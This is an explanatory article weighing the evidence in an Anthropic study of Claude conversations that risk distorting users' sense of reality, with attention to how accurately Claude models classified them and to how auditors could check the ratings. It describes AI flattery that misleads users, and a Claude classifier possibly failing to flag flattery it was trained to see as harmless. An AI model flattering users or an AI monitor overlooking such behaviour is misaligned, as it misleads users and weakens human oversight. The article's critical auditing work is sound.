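| Data and measurement | The reported accuracy tests, and how the instructions work on other conversations | Whether the ratings of these conversations were correct |
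| Causal estimate | That the authors don't blame any particular model for a rise in the rates during 2025 | What the users would have believed or done without Claude |
| Aggregation | The calculation that 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion | Whether other chatbots behave like Claude |
| Verdict | That "fewer than one in a thousand" agrees with 0.076% | Whether that is a lot |

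The data and measurement are the hardest part for an outsider to check, because Anthropic holds the conversations and can't publish them without exposing its users' private lives. To protect that privacy, nobody read the raw conversations in the main sample. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that others could repeat the study with different assistants. Finding a similar rate for those assistants would make the method more credible, but it wouldn't show that the figure for Claude was right.

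The main evidence that the ratings were accurate is a test on 50 conversations that a person also rated. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could produce most of them. The 0.076% rated severe is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that would produce about 1,100 false cases. At that error rate, a test on 50 conversations has about a 60% chance of including no such errors, so it can't rule this out.

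The analysis can also err in the other direction. In a separate test, the first model removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment or a related factor. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and warn against treating the results as precise.

Another concern is that a Claude model rated Claude's conversations. About one in eight of them involved Opus 4.5, the model that did the rating. If Anthropic's training taught its models to regard a certain kind of flattery as harmless, the assistant might use it and the classifier might fail to flag it. Training could also make the classifier too strict. Comparing the ratings with another Claude model's would not rule out these errors, since both models might have learned the same standard. Anthropic could run another developer's model on its own computers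 and compare the ratings without sending the conversations elsewhere.

Independent auditors could also read some of the conversations in confidence, much as Krewski's team examined Harvard's records on air pollution. They could fairly easily estimate the share of severe ratings that were mistaken, since reading 300 of the 1,140 flagged conversations would give a figure accurate to within about five percentage points. Finding severe cases that the models had missed would take far more work. Even if the models had missed another 1,140, the auditors would have to read about 3,900 of the remaining conversations at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
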